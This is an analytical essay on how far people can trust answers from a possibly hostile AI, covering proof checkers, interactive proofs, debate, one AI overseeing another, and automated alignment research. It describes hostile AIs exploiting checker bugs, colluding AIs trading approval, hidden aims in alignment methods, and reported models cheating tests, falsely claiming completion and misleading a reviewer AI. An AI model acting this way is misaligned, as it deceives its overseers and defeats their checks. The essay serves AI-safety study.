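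Asking only for probabilities lowers u because the group still has to find a drug by searching through candidates and using the system to judge them. Such a search tends to collect the system's mistakes. Suppose 10,000 molecules would treat the disease, but only 90 of them are safe. If the system wrongly passes one dangerous molecule in 1,000, about ten dangerous ones will pass along with the 90 safe ones. A drug picked at random from those that pass will then be dangerous about 10% of the time, even though the system made very few errors and none were deliberate.

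Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for more dangerous systems, where it would estimate whether those systems' proposals would cause harm. The group could then ask a more capable AI for the drug and reject any design that the Scientist AI judged unsafe. A hostile AI that could predict those judgements would offer one of the ten dangerous molecules every time.

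## Checking an answer before using it

A check that never passed a bad answer would protect the group even from a hostile AI that could predict the check's results. People have checks close to that standard for only some kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | How people can check it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A small program tests every step | The theorem may not be the one people needed |
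| Program with a specification | Someone proves that it meets the specification, or tests it on sample inputs | The specification may leave something out |
| Experimental prediction | Run the experiment | The theory behind it may fail in cases nobody tried |
| Design | Build prototypes and run trials | Faults may appear only at full size or after years |
| Advice | Compare it with other advice and with the adviser's record | Nobody sees what would have happened otherwise |

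Answers get harder to check from the top of the table to the bottom, so u falls and d rises.

An AI that guessed the results of 20 yes-or-no experiments would get them all right about once in a million tries, so 20 correct predictions are excellent evidence that the AI understands the subject. They are much weaker evidence that it will be honest when more is at stake, and the same is true of honest answers to test questions.

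A group can sometimes make an answer easier to check by rewording the question. Instead of asking for advice on whether a bridge is safe, the group could ask for a proof, from the standard equations of mechanics, that no beam carries more than half its breaking load with 200 lorries on the bridge. A program can check that proof, but the result accounts for rust only if the equations do.

### Proofs from a hostile author

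A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. For example, one rule allows the line "B" if "A" and "if A then B" appear earlier. A proof checker tests each line in order against the rules and rejects the whole proof if any line fails. Human readers may let a step through because the author is famous or the prose is confident, but a checker applies the same test to every line, regardless of who wrote it. A valid proof is therefore just as good when it comes from an AI that is hostile to its users.

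People do have to trust the checker. Lean, the language used for most of the recent AI proofs, checks every proof with a core program called the kernel, which is small enough for specialists to read in full. The AI can write a million lines of proof without adding to the code that people have to trust.

A hostile AI would still look for a bug in the kernel. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) warn that a more general AI could exploit defects in a specialised mathematical tool to manipulate the people who rely on it. They focus on computer algebra systems, which calculate things like integrals without proving the result, and want developers to connect these systems to proof checkers. A second checker written by a separate team also helps. If each checker has a 1% chance of containing a bug that the AI can exploit, the chance that both do is one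 in 10,000, provided the teams don't tend to make the same mistakes.

An author can also cheat without finding a bug. Lean lets authors add their own axioms, so an author can add the theorem itself as an axiom and then prove it in one line. Lean also has a keyword, "sorry", that lets an author leave a step unproved. Both tricks appear in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an article by the software company noze on what such checks leave open. Both are easy to catch because Lean can report which axioms a proof depends on and whether it skipped a step.

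### Whether the specification says what people meant

A checker compares an answer with a specification, which people have to get right. Suppose the group asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the AI can supply a valid proof that it does. The group can add that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, which rules out that program. The new specification still allows a program that sorts the list and also emails it to a stranger.

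Nobody can formally prove that a specification captures what people meant, because the thing they meant isn't a formal statement.

Experts can disagree about whether an answer meets the request even in mathematics, where requests are unusually precise. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. Existence is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof ran to 1,147 pages and that a committee of five physicists kept it private at first so that they could check it. After the committee released the Lean code, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI had produced only a weak kind of existence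 proof. The official statement of the problem excludes that kind unless the author also proves further properties of the theory. If Woit is right, the proof could be valid and still leave the prize question open. He added in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments of this result mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. That check is useful, but it doesn't show that the claims are the ones the prize asks for.

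An answer may also contain more than the checker has tested. In September 2026 OpenAI published a paper, with a Lean proof, which argues that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the paper with the Lean code and finds that they don't match. For example, the paper bounds one quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so Lean has verified a weaker statement than the one in the paper.

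They reproduced the effect with the school-level problem of showing that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a wrong proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn their proof into Lean, it found the correct factors without saying so and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted this proof, although the one they had submitted was wrong.

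Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs. The research group would be in danger if it relied on the paper, because a hostile AI could attach a valid certificate to a document with a false lemma that someone might later build on.

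Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result covers every possible text, including the most ambiguous, so people may still be able to settle the meaning of one short theorem. A sensible precaution is to keep the formal statement short, ask several people who did not write it to explain what it means, and rely on nothing else the AI sent.

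### Random challenges

In the earlier test with two shuffled networks, each round halves a lying AI's chance of getting away with the lie. After k rounds that chance is at most 1/2ᵏ, or about one in a trillion after 40. Greater intelligence doesn't help the AI, because it has no information about the secret coin flip.

Computer scientists call such a conversation an *interactive proof*. The same idea can check claims about numbers that are far too large to count. Suppose the AI claims to know how many ways of setting x₁ and x₂ to 0 or 1 make "x₁ or x₂" true. (Anyone can see that the answer is 3, but the method also works with hundreds of variables.) The tester first rewrites the formula as

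g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

which is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The arithmetic wraps round at 101, so that 102 counts as 1.

1. The AI sends a formula for the total in terms of x₁ alone. The honest formula is g(x₁, 0) + g(x₁, 1) = x₁ + 1. The tester puts in 0 and 1, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3.
2. The tester picks a random value for x₁ from 0 to 100, say 5. The AI's formula gives 6, so the AI now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6.
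3. The AI sends a formula for g(5, x₂), which is 5 − 4x₂. The tester puts in 0 and 1, gets 5 and 1, and confirms that they add up to 6.
4. The tester picks a random value for x₂, say 7. The AI's formula gives −23. The tester works out g(5, 7) directly, also gets −23, and accepts the claim.

An AI that claimed the answer was 4 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 2x₁ + 1. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula agrees with the true one for at most one of the 101 values the tester might pick. For any other value, the AI must defend a second false claim, and the direct calculation at the end will probably expose it. The AI's total chance of escaping detection is at most 2 in 101. If the tester replaces 101 with a 20-digit prime, the chance is negligible even with hundreds of variables.

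In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir extended this method to every question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe.

A 2022 proposal applied Shamir's result to an unaligned AI. People seal the AI in a box with an automatic tester, and only the tester's verdict leaves the box. Christiano's procedure for narrowing down a single answer failed because the AI could falsely claim that no solution met a requirement. Under the new proposal, people accept such a claim only if the AI proves it. They can ask for the shortest design that meets a specification and, if several are equally short, for the first in alphabetical order. Only one design fits that description, so the AI can't choose which design it gives them.

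The AI can still refuse to prove anything, and a hostile AI might refuse exactly those questions whose answers would help most, steering the group towards a plan it prefers. The proposed remedy is to decide in advance which question will follow each result, and to treat a late answer as a refusal. According to the proposal, this may not be enough, and the problem could be fatal. The proposal also leaves open how much extra computing the AI would need to prove its answers. The method suits requests for software or hardware with a precise specification, and perhaps for molecular machines, since chemistry follows mathematical laws. Like the network disguise, it can't help with requests that nobody knows how to state precisely.

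### Can people check an answer that matters?

The 2022 proposal replied to an essay Yudkowsky wrote the same year. He argued against the hope that people could ask an unaligned AI for a plan to save the world, read the plan, and carry it out only if it looked safe. By saving the world he meant stopping anyone else from building an AI that destroys it, and he called an action powerful enough to do this "pivotal". He claimed no pivotal output is "humanly checkable".

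He argues that such a plan must rely on something people don't know, because otherwise they could already carry it out. They therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do. He compares them to people in the thirteenth century with an accurate design for an air conditioner. They could study the design and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the device relies on laws of physics they have never heard of.

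They could, however, build the machine and feel it cool a room, but this would not reveal all its effects. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as coolants around 1930, and chemists did not discover that these chemicals threatened the ozone layer until 1974.

Yudkowsky's argument is much weaker for answers at the top of the table. Someone who could never find the factors of a large number can still check them by multiplying, without learning how the AI found them. He could reply that knowing a number's factors won't save the world. A plan to save it has to act on the world, and nobody can fully specify which effects are acceptable.

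Christiano replied within weeks that checking research is often much easier than producing it. He also doubted that everything depends on one decisive act. If AI can help through many ordinary pieces of research, people can evaluate each piece separately, and no single answer has to both save the world and be safe to trust.

OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes partly supports both men. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop its solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, so checking took about a fifth as long as finding. But mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument seven weeks later. They could be confident that the theorem was true long before they understood why, whereas a group that has to foresee a plan's effects also needs to understand the reasoning behind it.

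John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubted Christiano's general rule. Wentworth's best-known example is also an air conditioner, the portable type with a single hose. It blows air out of the room, which draws warm air in from outside, so it cools less well than a model with two hoses. Buyers can inspect the machine, use it for years and read thousands of reviews, yet the worse design still sells well. Christiano thought the loss was too small to prove that buyers were making a mistake. Wentworth later argued, more theoretically, that solutions are quick to check for problems in NP but not for problems in general. For instance, writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop.

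The record of human science favours Christiano, but most of it comes from authors who weren't trying to deceive anyone. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel got invented data past referees and editors in more than 50 papers before three junior colleagues reported him in 2011. His deception was fairly crude, and his readers knew as much psychology as he did. An unaligned AI could be far more careful, and its readers would know less than it does.

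### How often the answers are right

There are now figures for how often AI gives a useful answer to a hard mathematics question. They cover a narrow range of questions and come from models that nobody has shown to be hostile.

The largest batch is the 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of results, that OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on 6 October 2026. They came from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and that 42% have a complete Lean certificate.

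| Outcome | Number | Share of problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed as a full or partial result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Claimed as a full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Has a complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 3.9% |

The lowest figure is close to GPT-6 Astra's formally verified 3% (two of 68) in *FrontierMath Erdős*. This may be a coincidence, since the problems and budgets differed. OpenAI has not listed the problems its model failed to solve, so nobody outside the company can judge how hard the 4,000 were. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks it should list them. He also distrusts OpenAI's statement that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he advises people to treat the statement as unverified until they can run the model themselves.

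Failed attempts also add to the cost of a solution. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems, and the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If only one attempt in 25 worked, each solution would have cost up to $50,000, counting the failures.

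OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts in its October batch a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more and says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the batch, but the true error rate is probably higher because an early audit is unlikely to have found everything. The three withdrawals also show that errors in a batch can be linked, so one mistake may invalidate many answers that look separate.

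As of late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share of results with a Lean certificate at about 42%. It reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that Lean has not checked. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that, even for the certified results, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems.

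Expert attention is scarce. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and one had a formal verification. If a specialist needed a week for each, checking all 722 manuscripts would take almost 14 years of work. Some may take much longer, since one mathematician could not understand the paper about one of his favourite problems.

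In a project that screened 700 of Erdős's conjectures, experts graded 200 of the AI's proposed solutions. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 were valid solutions to a misreading of the problem. A proof checker would have caught the 137 flawed solutions, but it would have accepted all 63 of the others if someone had given it the same misreading as its specification.

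When most answers are wrong, even a good human reviewer's rare mistakes can make up a large share of the accepted answers, as they did in the search for a safe drug. If 5% of answers are right, and a reviewer accepts all of those and only 5% of the wrong ones, almost half of the accepted answers are wrong. A checker that accepts only one in a million wrong answers would let almost none through.

Who announces the success also matters. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers the keeper of the problem list had missed.

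Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies in which AI agents worked on the research questions behind unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Those authors had already worked on the same questions, and a group with a question nobody had worked on would have no such judges.

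### Advice that nobody can check

When the group can't check an answer, it has to decide how far to trust the adviser. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed studying this with chess, because programs already play it far better than people do. A player is randomly assigned either a friendly adviser, who wants the player to win, or a hostile one, who wants the player to lose. The player knows only how likely each is.

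Sometimes the player should follow advice without understanding it. Miller and colleagues imagine a prize behind one of N doors and an adviser who knows which. The player should open the named door if the adviser's chance of being friendly is above 1/N. With ten doors and a 15% chance of friendliness, a player who follows the advice finds the prize 15% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. If the chance of friendliness is 5%, avoiding the named door may not help, because a hostile adviser who expected this would name the door with the prize.

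A chess player who is losing badly has the same reason to take risks as the people in the desperate world. Suppose she has a 2% chance of winning alone and a friendly adviser would raise it to 50%. She should obey even an adviser who has only a 10% chance of being friendly, because that gives her a 5% chance of winning. In an even game, where she would win half the time alone, obeying the same adviser would cut her chance to 10% at most.

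In less extreme positions, the player has to judge each suggestion. A hostile adviser needs moves that look good and fail several turns later, because the player will stop listening after an obvious blunder. A friendly adviser may do better to suggest a slightly worse move that the player can understand, because the best move can look absurd to a weaker player. A hostile adviser can also copy anything a friendly one might say to prove its good intentions.

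Miller and colleagues wanted to train programs in all these roles and find out when the player learns to ignore its adviser. If it ignored every adviser with less than a 40% chance of being friendly, that would be a worse sign for future oracles than if it ignored only those below 20%.

In 2023, LessWrong users played a few games of what they called deception chess. A weak player got advice from three stronger human players, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. So few games can't show how often a weak player will pick out the honest adviser, and human advisers are much closer to the player's level than an advanced AI would be.

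Miller and colleagues also suggested letting a friendly and a hostile adviser debate in front of the player. Other researchers have tested debate, though not with chess. In a typical test, a judge chooses between two answers. The judge first hears either one adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer, or two advisers who argue for opposite answers and can rebut each other.

In the most recent of these experiments, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge disputed factual claims, including claims about COVID-19. People's judgements were about 10% more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak AI models as judges and stronger ones as advisers. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every type of task, but not always better than when they answered alone. Debate helped most when the debaters had read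 a text that the judge could not see.

Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about texts hidden from the judges. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time with no help, while AI judges scored 76% and 48%. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges were right 84% of the time with two human debaters and 74% with one human adviser. But when Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people short written arguments for both answers, with little or no chance for the two sides to respond to each other, the arguments did not help.

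In the studies with the biggest gains, software marked which quotations really came from the text, so debaters could choose misleading quotations but could not invent them. In a debate about a new drug, the judge could verify much less, since most of the evidence would come from the debaters. All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because the researchers could not otherwise have scored the judges.

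Debate protects the judge only if the two advisers really oppose each other. Yudkowsky expected advanced AIs to cooperate, as he had argued about Christiano's genies. In his 2022 essay, he imagined an AI that designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and a second AI that checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs.

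## Asking a misaligned AI how to align AI

If two misaligned AIs might make a deal, a group gains little by having one check the other's work. The group needs an AI it can trust, and it could try asking a capable AI how to build one. FAWS and Yudkowsky both singled out this question, and a sound answer to it is probably worth more than one to any other question. A working method for aligning AI would lower d for every later question, so the group could then ask for its drug too.

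The answer to how to align AI may also be the one people are least able to check. Researchers can try a drug on a few volunteers before millions take it, but they can test a method for aligning very capable AI only on weaker systems or on the capable system itself, where failure may be catastrophic.

### The genie at the window

sudo (2022), in *Would you ask a genie to give you the solution to alignment?*, asked LessWrong readers to imagine that a magical genie appears at their bedroom window. Nobody has aligned it. Would they ask it for the solution to AI alignment?

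Of the two readers who answered, JBlack would probably ask for nothing and hope that the genie went away. JBlack reasoned that an immensely powerful unaligned being was already loose and would do whatever it was inclined to do, so asking would make little difference. Josh Snider replied three years later that if the alternative was the genie doing nothing, the best choice was to take the solution and spend a lifetime testing it.

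JBlack and Snider disagree mostly about how dangerous the genie is if no one asks it anything. JBlack assumes it is dangerous anyway, while Snider assumes it will do nothing unless asked. A company whose most capable AI already runs on its servers is partly in the situation JBlack assumes, because some of the danger exists before anyone types a question.

Snider's plan also needs tests that would reveal a flaw, and it needs everyone else to wait for the results.

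### Whether a solution exists in writing

Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in this debate, thinks a solution exists. In his 2022 essay on MIRI's website, he imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains the simple ideas that work in practice. He thinks that with this book, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to a change in the design of neural networks. For decades most designers used the sigmoid, a fairly complicated function that made networks with many layers hard to train. Researchers later found that max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, worked far better, and anyone could have used it from the start if they had known.

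Yudkowsky also sets a low standard for success. He would accept an AI that performed some enormously useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A request for an AI that meets this standard is more likely to have an answer than a request for one that shares human values perfectly, which may have none.

There may still be no single solution to alignment that an AI could write down. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a research programme in which people and AIs must produce a new safety assessment for each generation of AI. If alignment works like that, an answer that is right for one system could be wrong for its successor.

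A proof that safe AI is possible would not help much with building it. Yudkowsky already believes it is possible, but he expects people to fail because they don't know which methods work. A reliable answer that safe AI is impossible would be more useful, since it would give people a strong reason never to build superintelligence. But people could not trust that answer from a possibly hostile AI without a proof, and the proof would need a mathematical definition of "safe", which nobody has.

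A capable AI may well know an alignment method that works. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) remarks that AIs that escaped human control would probably have to solve the alignment problem eventually. An AI that builds a more capable successor has to make sure that the successor shares its aims. This makes it more likely that an answer exists and that the AI can find it. But a method for giving an AI chosen aims may work equally well for any aims, so a hostile AI could supply a method that works and hide its own aims in the details.

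### Using one monster against another

In 2022 Wentworth called plans that use one AI to oversee, debate or help design another "Godzilla strategies". He compared them to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He argued that the mayor should refuse even if her researchers have an answer to every problem she can think of, because such plans are brittle. Something nobody foresaw will go wrong, and the city will be left with at least one giant monster. He worried that long discussions of the known problems lead people to think a plan will work once it deals with them.

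Many readers objected that engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts all the time. One worked for a company that had sold billions of dollars' worth of products that rely on software to detect and repair hardware failures. Another argued that adding a safeguard makes all the safeguards less likely to fail together, unless they always fail in the same cases. Wentworth replied that data storage rests on the theory of Shannon and Hamming, which engineers can use to determine exactly which errors a code can correct, and that he would be far more hopeful if alignment had a theory that strong. He added that a new safeguard helps only if it doesn't create new ways to fail.

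An imperfect safeguard can help, but it helps less if it shares blind spots with the other safeguards. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous designs. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one dangerous design in 1,000. But if 8% of dangerous designs exploit a weakness that all three share, perhaps because the same company trained them on similar data, adding the second and third reviewers lowers the share of missed designs from 10% to 8% at best.

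Another reader pointed out that people could divide the same computing power between two different AIs, rather than adding a second monster, and reward whichever was more helpful. Wentworth answered that people are like an annoying fly to Godzilla, and nothing they offer would affect the fight. That seems right if the AI could easily overpower its owners, but wrong if it still depends on them for its computers and electricity.

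### Capable enough to help, too weak to deceive

Yudkowsky argues that no AI is both weak enough to be harmless and strong enough to stop another company from destroying the world. If he is right, an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to ask. People would also have to get alignment right on what he calls the "first critical try", because a failure with a system that dangerous would leave nobody to try again.

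A reader of his essay argued that an AI could be capable enough to help with alignment but not capable enough to deceive the people checking its work. The reader imagined an AI as capable as ten copies of the mathematician Terence Tao working for 20 years on an alignment textbook, which today's experts would then check. Humans evolved to resist liars but not to do mathematics, so an AI whose abilities all improved at the same rate should surpass people at mathematics long before it surpassed them at deception. The experts could also reset the AI, ask for several textbooks and compare them, since the AI would struggle to plant the same subtle error in ten separate runs without communication between them.

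Other readers disputed the idea that an AI could be good at solving alignment without also being good at deceiving people. One argued that alignment is mostly a problem about agents and deception, so an AI can't solve it without understanding both. Another noted that an aligned AI wouldn't stay aligned if outsiders could hack it. Designing a secure one takes a talent for imagining attacks, and an AI with superhuman talent for this would probably be good at deceiving people too. The first reader replied that plenty of people who are brilliant at computer security are poor at manipulating anyone.

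The evidence since then has gone against the ordering that the middle range relies on, in which AI learns to solve hard problems well before it becomes highly persuasive. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds, in the same year that models began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. But those experiments did not test whether an AI could mislead a team of specialists who expect a trick and have months to look for it.

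A weaker AI might be safe to ask and still not help enough. Eli, a LessWrong contributor, published a paraphrase of a conversation with Wentworth about this. Eli thought it fairly likely that safe AIs could do at least half of alignment research. Wentworth replied that this would only double the speed of research, and that people would either solve the problem anyway or fall short by more than a factor of ten. Eli largely agreed, but thought AIs might do more than 90% of the work, which would make research over ten times as fast. Wentworth said his remarks were off the cuff, and neither of them had evidence for the factor of ten.

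AI companies already rely on this kind of help. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that before late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were using language models to interpret the inner workings of other models, monitor their reasoning and spot attempted misuse.

### Asking for research instead of a solution

Carlsmith proposes a more modest goal than a full solution, which is to build AIs that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks this is probably much easier than building an aligned superintelligence, and that these AIs could do the remaining work much faster than people. He sees three main threats to the plan: people may fail to evaluate the research, the AIs may secretly work against them, and companies may not give the work enough time, data or money.

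People can evaluate research by studying the work or by considering who produced it and how. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob could not have invented anything so elaborate. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would prove much less. An alignment proposal is likewise weaker evidence when it comes from a more capable author whose motives nobody knows.

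Some research is also much easier to evaluate than the rest. If the aim is to improve a score, people can check the score. Most science is harder to judge, but experiments and mathematics expose many mistakes. Carlsmith puts philosophy and futurism in a third group, where people mostly have to judge arguments by thinking about them and have a poor record. Alignment research includes all three kinds. He wants AIs to do a huge amount of the work that experiments can check, including research on how to evaluate the rest. For example, researchers could train an AI on easy physics problems and test whether it stays reliable on harder ones, to help predict how it will do on problems nobody can check. He warns that this fails if the AI is deliberately misleading the researchers.

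In the forum discussion *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a commenter thought that alignment research might be harder to automate than capabilities research, however hard people work at it. The commenter's reason was that companies can measure progress in AI capabilities by revenue or, later, by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces, but they have to rely on fallible human judgement to assess alignment.

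Bowkis and colleagues at AISI argue that the plan could end in catastrophe even if no AI sabotages it. Developers train AIs to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. People also can't directly observe whether a very capable AI would misbehave when it had the chance, so they have to combine indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, into one judgement. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%.

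In most sciences, later work eventually corrects mistakes like this. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and being wrong for decades did little harm. But a group that relied on a mistaken safety assessment might release a misaligned AI before anyone noticed the error.

Bowkis and colleagues also cite results from developers who gave models impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. If a complete solution to alignment doesn't exist or is beyond an AI's ability, the group should expect some of the answers it gets to be fake, even from an AI with no plan to harm anyone.

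### Who would have written this?

Asking for too much can be dangerous for a different reason if the AI works by prediction. Developers first train a language model to predict text from the internet, and the model continues a prompt as the start of a document. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a very capable model that only predicts. If someone prompts it with the opening of a paper that fully solves alignment, its continuation depends on who would most likely have written such a paper.

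Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with chess. In 1990, a reader who found a record of an exceptionally strong game would have assumed that human champions played it. By 2022, the players were almost certainly computers. Similarly, as AI improves, a model asked for extraordinary work becomes more likely to imitate an AI author, and that author might be misaligned. When Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write an essay on the future of AI, it ended by crediting the essay to "an AI writer".

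Suppose a model assigns a one in 10,000 chance that people will fully solve alignment next year. It also assigns a one in 1,000 chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists, and an even chance that such an AI would publish a fake solution. The fake is then five times as likely as the real solution, so the model, if asked for next year's solution, should imitate the hostile AI about 83% of the time. If someone instead asks for a useful paper on one small problem, which people have an even chance of writing, that figure falls to about 0.1%.

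This matters even if the model is not superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it would be unwise to trust a human researcher who was trying hard to say exactly what a hostile superintelligence would say. They considered having the model imagine a world where such an AI is unlikely, for instance after a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. But the model would still assign some probability to a hostile AI already existing and having faked the evidence. They also considered accepting only proofs that a machine can check, but almost nothing that people want from a powerful AI comes in that form. Their simplest advice is to ask for less, and never for more than the model can do, since that adds danger without improving the answer.

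It is uncertain how far this argument applies to current systems. After the prediction stage, developers train models further to follow instructions and solve problems, and Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether the resulting models still behave like predictors. The argument is stronger against the entries in Armstrong's contest that asked an oracle to predict future research, because such an oracle is a predictor by design.

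### What automated researchers have done

Researchers have now tested AI on a measurable part of alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery, making up facts and giving in to prompts designed to get round safeguards.

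For each behaviour, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. On each of three to five tests, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

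A model that rose from 60% to 80% on a test would therefore score 0.5. The program combined the test scores using a geometric mean, which lowers the overall score more than an ordinary average would when a method does badly on one test. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.04 have an ordinary average of 0.35 but a geometric mean of 0.22. The program also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

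The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, improved results on a test Claude had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

That comparison favours Claude because the people each submitted an idea without seeing any results, while Claude's winning method was the best of roughly 150 it had tried and scored. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both improved the scores and passed the check on general ability. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. The result is better evidence that an AI can search quickly and cheaply through many methods once people have built good tests. Starting Claude with a human idea did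 not improve its results.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to raise the alignment score of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, to 65%. The version Anthropic released after full training scored 72%. This experiment is closer to the research group's goal of having a weaker AI help align a stronger one. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the same ten behaviours.

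This work was fairly safe to hand over because the tests served as a specification. A group that asks how to align a superintelligence has no comparable tests. Chen and colleagues note that their method can't address failures that are too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for them. They also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

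The experiment is also weak evidence about how an AI that wants the research to fail would behave. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the AI resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating. However, Opus 4.8 itself confirmed the suspected cases, so the checker and the AIs doing the research could share blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say those AIs were not trying hard to avoid detection.

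Whether reviewers would notice deliberate flaws is therefore a separate question, and researchers have begun to build tests for it. In a 2026 benchmark, reviewers try to find and repair sabotage in machine learning code, and Chen and colleagues suggest using similar tests to develop better controls. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Good results on either would be encouraging, but both cover only flaws that people or current AIs know how to plant.

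### The disagreement that changes the decision

A wrong answer to most questions wastes time, but a wrong answer about alignment can be catastrophic if people believe it and build a powerful AI on it. Poor checking therefore raises d and lowers the chance of getting a useful answer.

Suppose a group thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI's answer will be sound and a 70% chance that it contains a flaw that would be fatal if anyone used it. Reviewers accept every sound answer and miss 10% of the flawed ones. Then d is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%, and u is 0.3/0.93, or about 32%. The chance of survival if the group asks is

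(1 − d)[u × s₁ + (1 − u) × s₀]

With s₀ at 50% and s₁ at 90%, that is 58.5%, so the group should ask. The table changes one assumption at a time.

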